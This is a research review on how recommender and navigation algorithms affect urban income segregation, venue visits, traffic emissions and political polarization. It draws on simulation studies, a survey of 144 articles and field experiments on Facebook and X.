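If more people go to the same places, they might also meet a wider mix of others. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Two of the nine authors, Giovanni Mauro and Luca Pappalardo, belong to the Pisa group. The lead authors are at Northeastern University in Boston, and the others work there, at New York University or at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento. The study is therefore a joint extension of the Pisa work rather than an independent test of it.

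Weng and colleagues used phone location data from 4,000 residents of each area, and 8,000 in Chicago, split equally among four income groups. They inferred each person's income from their home neighborhood. The simulation covers about three years and changes only where these residents eat. A recommender can suggest only restaurants within a realistic distance, and it stops suggesting a restaurant for the rest of the week once that restaurant has received 1.5 times its real visits. Everyone else in the data visits the same places they did in reality.

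The measure of segregation compares the people around someone with an even mix:

S = (2/3) Σ |τ_q − 1/4|

The sum runs over the four income groups, and τ_q is a person's exposure to group q, weighted by time spent at each venue. A person with an even mix scores 0, and one who meets only one group scores 1. A person whose exposure to the four groups is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 0.27.

The study also has a control that the shop and venue simulations lack, in which the recommender trains once and never again. The difference between the two versions is the effect of retraining. These are the results for Boston at full adoption, where accuracy is a score for predicting people's real later visits:

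| Recommender | How it ranks venues | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues unvisited, with retraining | Venues unvisited, without retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UR-POI | The person's own most frequent places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% | 15% |
| ItemKNN | Places similar to those the person visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% | 5% |
| UserKNN | Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% | 19% |
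| Markov | Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% | 12% |
| None (real visits) | – | – | 0.291 | – | – |

In all four areas, the more accurate recommenders left people more segregated. UR-POI, the most accurate, raised segregation by 15–21% over the real level because it kept sending people back to their usual places. It is an extreme case, since listing places someone already favors barely counts as recommending. With UserKNN and Markov, people of different incomes mixed more than in real life, but they gathered in fewer venues. A recommender can therefore reduce the harm to people while increasing the harm to businesses.

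Across the four areas, 21–71% of venues had no visits from simulated residents in the preceding three months, and retraining caused 55–75% of this loss. A recommender that learns only from the last four months stops suggesting a venue that nobody visited in that time, and if everyone follows the recommender, the venue can never regain visitors. These results are the clearest evidence in the strand's simulations that the retraining loop itself does damage. However, the size of the loss depends on assuming that everyone adopts the recommender, and the researchers found fewer unvisited venues in Boston at lower adoption rates. An unvisited venue also hasn't necessarily closed, because the simulated residents are a small sample of the city.

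Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that moves less popular venues up the list. In Boston, it cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75% while reducing accuracy by less than 15%, and it lowered segregation with three of the four recommenders. Weng and colleagues point out that a platform that judged recommenders by accuracy alone would reject this change, which fits Pedreschi and colleagues' argument that a technical fix can exist and go unused.

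### Navigation services

Traffic gives a more direct test of the strand's central claim because researchers can measure emissions and lost time. It is not obvious that more even listening is a benefit or that a popular restaurant is a harm.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities*, simulated an hour of driving in Florence, Milan and Rome. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026 under a new title. The researchers credit URBAI and other grants but not HumanE AI Net, so the study is parallel work by some of the same people. They drew trips from GPS records of private cars and requested a route for each trip from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They then simulated the traffic, including queues and traffic lights, with 0 to 100% of drivers using navigation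 services.

Drivers without a service take the route with the shortest estimated travel time. To imitate incomplete knowledge and habit, the program produces these estimates by multiplying each road's expected travel time by a random factor that differs for each road and driver.

At full adoption, drivers used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan than with no service at all. This direction follows largely from the set-up, because unaided drivers get random variation and the services tend to give everyone on the same trip the same route. The effect on CO2 in heavy traffic was less predictable:

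- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70–80% of drivers used a service, at about 27% below the level with no service. Beyond that, the benefit shrank.
- In Milan, emissions kept falling up to full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom, by 19–22%. With Bing Maps and Mapbox the benefit peaked at about 12%, at adoption rates of 60–70%.
- In Rome, the best rate ranged from 20% to 70%, with an average saving of only 3%. Past certain thresholds, four services raised emissions above the level with no service, by between 0.5% (TomTom's fastest route) and 9.1% (Bing Maps).

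A threshold is therefore common, but a net increase was reported in only four of the 18 combinations of city and service. TomTom's eco-friendly routing followed the same pattern as the other services, which supports the argument that a route stops being green when too many drivers take it.

The simulated services did not account for the jams they caused, because the researchers had to request routes based on past traffic. Live data would have described the real city, not the simulated one. Real services can steer later drivers around a new jam, so the simulation may exaggerate the harm at high adoption. The simulation also assumes that services route each driver separately, and Google Research confirms that the leading navigation products do this and do not yet optimize traffic as a whole.

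The thresholds also depend on the set-up. *Navigation Apps and Urban Sustainability* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's earlier experiments, which simulated about 15,000 cars in Milan. In those experiments, emissions were lowest when about half the drivers followed TomTom and highest when all or none did. In the later study of the same city, emissions kept falling as TomTom use rose to full adoption. The specific percentages from either study are therefore not a reliable basis for planning.

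The evidence on travel time is more limited. The later study measures roads and CO2, so it doesn't show whether drivers who follow the advice arrive sooner. In the earlier experiments, adding random variation to the suggested routes shortened the average trip and cut emissions, which suggests that identical advice was slowing drivers down. Studies from outside the group, reviewed by Mauro and colleagues, had mixed results. Arora and colleagues simulated Google Maps in Salt Lake City and found travel times 6.5% shorter on average. Perez-Prada and colleagues found that widespread eco-routing in congested traffic cut CO2 by 10% but made trips 28% longer.

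### How much depends on the simulated user

The main objection to all these studies is that simulated users behave as the modeler assumes. The researchers respond in three ways, and each helps with part of the problem.

The studies compare several recommenders, which guards against mistaking a quirk of one algorithm for a general law. The results for ItemKNN, for example, show that a recommender need not concentrate demand. But each study tests all its recommenders on the same simulated users, so an error in the model of those users affects every comparison.

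The simulations also start from real data, which determine how active people are and, in the city studies, roughly how far they travel. The data do not show how people react to suggestions. Amazon was also already suggesting products to shoppers when it recorded their purchases, so the data are not free of the influence of recommendations.

Finally, the simulations use explicit rules for how people choose without help, so others can criticize or replace them. The rules differ in quality. Mauro and colleagues use a movement model that other researchers have checked against real travel, while Barlacchi and colleagues describe their rule as a "structured null model", meaning a baseline for comparison. Weng and colleagues mostly avoid having to assume a rule, because simulated residents who ignore the recommender go where the real residents went.

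In the simulations with a feedback loop, everyone accepts suggestions at the same fixed rate, regardless of quality, so the results don't show how people decide whether to follow advice. A real shopper who kept seeing the same 25 items would probably start to ignore them, which would weaken the loop. Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how readily they accept advice, but cite earlier work in which such differences did not change the overall pattern. They call their study a "what-if analysis" and offer its results as conjectures for researchers to test on real platforms.

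## Studies of real platforms and their users

In studies of real platforms, researchers can observe how people respond to recommendations, which they had to assume in the simulations. The Pisa group and Emanuele Ferragina of Sciences Po in Paris led a survey of both kinds of research. Its first version, *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024, shortly before the grant ended. HumanE AI Net partly funded the survey.

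### What the survey covers

The survey covers 144 articles from several disciplines. A different group of authors handled each of the four settings (social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI). All the groups classified their articles by method and outcome, using the same categories as Pedreschi and colleagues.

The methods researchers use depend on who has the data. Online retail has the largest share of controlled studies, because shops want to know what increases sales and can easily keep two groups of customers apart. Simulations are the most common method in urban mapping, where the survey lists no controlled study of a real service. All the articles on generative AI are simulation studies.

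Social media is the largest group, with 53 articles. These are the numbers of studies the survey lists for each outcome there; many articles count toward several outcomes:

| Outcome | Real platforms or users, observational | Real platforms or users, controlled | Simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarization | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Echo chambers | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Filter bubbles | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Radicalization | 9 | 1 | 4 |
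| Concentration | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Inequality | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| All articles | 24 | 10 | 19 |

The study summaries by Pappalardo and colleagues do not support their conclusion that outcomes such as polarization "emerge consistently in all studies and platforms". All ten simulations produced polarization under at least some settings, and the three observational studies also reported signs of it. But the evidence is weakest in the five controlled studies, which are best suited to showing cause and effect. Four found no significant effect on political attitudes or polarization. The fifth, by Ludwig and colleagues with 750 participants, found no overall effect either, although long use of a recommender that favored negative news increased hostility between political camps.

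There is a similar gap for echo chambers. Most of the eight simulations produced them, but the three studies of real users found little evidence of them. One of these, by Bakshy and colleagues, followed 10 million Facebook users in the United States and found that people's own choices limited their exposure to diverse political news more than the algorithm did. By contrast, a later study of 208 million Facebook users by González-Bailón and colleagues, which the survey lists under filter bubbles and polarization, found that the algorithm narrowed that exposure further.

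An outside review of 55 studies, *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, found that results depend largely on the methods and data researchers choose. All the studies with clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces, such as records of who replied to whom. Traces from one platform are precise, but they leave out what people read and hear elsewhere, so they can make someone's range of information look narrower than it is.

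### YouTube and the user who clicks on everything

Findings about YouTube conflict even more sharply. Many researchers use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning accounts, and more recommendations from extremist or conspiracy channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues analyzed the browsing histories of 310,000 real people and found little sign that YouTube led them toward radical content.

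A simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues offers an explanation, because simulated users who blindly followed recommendations saw more extreme content, while those who chose according to their own tastes saw less. A sock puppet that clicks every suggestion has an adoption rate of 100%, which few people come close to. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Pisa simulations, whose largest effects often appear at full adoption.

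Not all automated audits found harm. Ibrahim and colleagues used 360 bots with six political profiles and found that YouTube steered them away from the far right more strongly than from the far left, but away from both. Audits also differ in the videos they choose, the period they cover and how their bots behave, so the type of account cannot explain every disagreement between them.

Cho and colleagues manipulated the search and watch histories of 108 undergraduates, using material on the 2016 US presidential election. The resulting recommendations reinforced the students' existing political beliefs. Pedreschi and colleagues cite this as evidence that a recommender can contribute to polarization, but mainly through the user's preferences. The sample was small and included only students, so the study shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is on YouTube.

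### Shoppers and listeners

The evidence on diversity is stronger because retailers have run large randomized trials. The survey finds that in many retail studies, recommenders increase individual diversity but reduce collective diversity. The Pisa simulations reproduced only part of this "diversity paradox".

Fleder and colleagues studied an online music store whose customers could register for personalized recommendations through an add-on to Apple's iTunes. They matched registered customers with similar customers to account for other differences between them. The people who received recommendations bought more songs, and their purchases became more similar. This was partly because they bought more, since two people who each buy 20 songs are more likely to have one in common than two people who each buy 10. But the mix of songs they bought also became more similar. Matching cannot rule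 out that people registered because their tastes were already changing.

Lee and Hosanagar avoided that problem by randomly assigning customers of a large North American retailer to see no recommendations, films that similar customers had bought, or films that similar customers had viewed. Both kinds of recommendation made each customer's purchases more varied but all customers' combined purchases less varied. This is the clearest real-world support for the paradox in the survey.

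In a trial with about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries, Holtz and colleagues found that personalized podcast recommendations made each person's listening less varied but increased the variety of what users listened to as a group. Donnelly and colleagues also found that personalization increased collective diversity at the furniture retailer Wayfair.

Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict between these results. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while the comparison groups on Spotify and at Wayfair saw the most popular items. That list pushes everyone toward the same few items, so almost any personalized list looks diverse by comparison. All three results could be correct, and which one matters depends on what a platform would show if it stopped personalizing.

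This explanation is incomplete. Matt and colleagues ran two music-store experiments, each with a control group that saw no recommendations. Collaborative filtering increased the diversity of total sales in one experiment and reduced it in the other.

There is some evidence of concentration on social media too. Su and colleagues compared Twitter's network before and after the introduction of its "Who to Follow" feature. The feature disproportionately suggested the most popular users, who gained more followers, which led the feature to suggest them more. This is one of the few observations of something like the human-AI feedback loop on a real platform, although other changes during the same period may have contributed. On YouTube, Kirdemir and colleagues found that recommendations were concentrated on a small fraction of videos, while Zhou and colleagues found that recommendations spread views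 over a wider variety of videos.

### Experiments with political feeds

Huszár and colleagues studied a multi-year experiment on nearly two million Twitter users. One group saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and the other saw the personalized timeline. Personalization amplified political messages, and mainstream right-leaning politicians and parties gained more than left-leaning ones. The far left and far right did not gain disproportionately compared with moderates. The experiment did not measure how the timeline affected users' beliefs.

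Meta and a team of outside researchers studied beliefs during the 2020 US election. For three months, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content, but more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably. In the same project, Nyhan and colleagues greatly reduced the amount of like-minded political content that more than 20,000 Facebook users saw, and again found no change in how polarized their beliefs were.

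Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested one type of content instead of the whole algorithm. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is hostility toward the other party, whereas the Pisa models measure the distance between opinions.

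The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. After three days without changes, the extension rearranged the treated participants' feeds for a week. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the change. One experiment pushed them far down the feed, and a parallel one inserted more of them, taken from other participants' feeds.

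Participants then rated people of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) when feeds had less hostile content and fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79) when they had more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in US partisan hostility. Both intervals nearly reach zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading their feeds, but not in the final survey.

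Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. This suggests that the fix might cost companies little, which bears on Pedreschi and colleagues' argument that profit motives stand in the way of technical fixes. However, reposts and likes were slightly lower, and on a platform of X's size even a small loss of activity could matter.

Piccardi and colleagues showed that feed ranking can affect hostility, but they did not test whether X's own algorithm does. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

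Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change altered affective polarization or which party people identified with.

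Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists' posts also made up a larger share of the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while news organizations' posts made up a smaller one (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they replaced an algorithm that people had been using for years. The study by Gauthier and colleagues also documents part of the feedback loop, since recommendations change whom people follow and therefore what they see later.

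Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users. They were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one sees. Facebook and X also differ in their users, content and owners.

Republicans and Independents appear to have accounted for most of the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans on some issues, even though it had no effect on affective polarization, or how much they dislike each other. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

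### What trials on individuals can miss

These experiments compare individuals, which is fully reliable only if one person's feed does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that controlled studies of recommenders often violate this assumption because people in the treatment and control groups influence each other.

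Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm makes people 10 points more hostile. Two points come from the order of posts in their own feed, and eight from everyone else writing angrier posts to get attention. A trial that gives 1% of users a chronological feed removes only the two points, because they still read what the other 99% write. The trial would show a small effect or none, although switching the algorithm off for everyone would eventually remove all 10 points.

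Interference can even reverse the sign of a result, because a small randomized trial measures an intervention's private benefit and misses its collective effect. In the earlier highway example, a trial that gave the advice to 10 drivers would save each of them almost 15 minutes, and the researchers would conclude that the advice works. But if 1,000 drivers got it, each would lose five minutes.

The Twitter experiment ran for years but did not measure attitudes. The experiments by Guess, Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues measured attitudes, but their treatments lasted only from one week to three months, and a feedback loop may take many rounds of retraining to appear. A recommender that serves a small treatment group also keeps learning from everyone else, so such a trial cannot show what would happen if the whole platform changed.

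None of this is evidence that a collective effect exists. Interference can hide a benefit as easily as a harm, and the true effect may be close to zero. If people use interference to dismiss every null result, no trial could count against the claim that algorithms polarize society. The positive results on X do not establish whether a collective effect exists either, because they too are differences between individuals.

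A better test would assign whole communities to treatment or control. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest drawing the two groups from different social communities to limit contact between them. If a platform changed the feed for everyone in some communities and no one in others, the comparison would include most of the influence members have on each other, so a null result would be strong evidence against the collective claim. The disadvantage is lower precision, because a trial with 40 communities has only 40 independent units to compare, however many members they have.

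### A news classifier that learned the wrong thing

Studies of feeds also depend on correctly labeling what people see. The network had difficulty with this in a micro-project that aimed to build a less biased recommender for European news. AI4Europe lists the participants as Lorenzo Bellomo, Virginia Morini, Paolo Ferragina, Giulio Rossetti and Dino Pedreschi, from the University of Pisa, the Scuola Normale Superiore and CNR.

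The researchers collected millions of articles and added information about each news outlet, including its political leaning, from the website Eurotopics. They then trained a classifier to predict the leaning of individual articles. Because nobody had labeled the articles individually, each one received its outlet's label.

The researchers used explainable AI, a set of methods for finding out what a model bases its predictions on, and discovered that the classifier was recognizing the outlet. If every article from a newspaper is labeled "left", a model can predict the label just by learning the newspaper's style or recurring phrases, even for a sports report. A recommender that used this classifier to mix viewpoints might only be mixing outlets.

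In response, the team built another dataset with seven broad topics so they could remove sports, gossip and other articles without a political slant. This would make the labels more accurate but might not remove the shortcut, because the remaining political articles would still be written in their outlet's style. Testing the classifier on newspapers absent from its training data would show whether it had learned anything more general. The project's record lists the two datasets as its concrete result and the recommender as future work.

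### The data researchers still lack

Pedreschi and colleagues want data on each round of the feedback loop, covering what the platform recommended, how users reacted, and how the platform retrained its recommender on those reactions.

In an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues recorded what appeared in participants' feeds and how people responded. Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred volunteers, and collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. But browser extensions cover only volunteers on desktop computers, and they cannot show when or how X retrained its algorithm. Platforms have this information and sometimes run controlled studies of their own, but they are reluctant to share the results, as Pappalardo and colleagues note.

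Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to society in the EU. In 2024, Pappalardo and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how this access would work. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, too late for the experiments described here, which relied on volunteers or on a company's cooperation.

In principle, such requests could cover recommendations, reactions and retraining. But even complete records would show only what happened under the algorithm the platform ran. To learn how a different algorithm would affect a whole community, someone has to change the feed, which researchers cannot do with data access alone.
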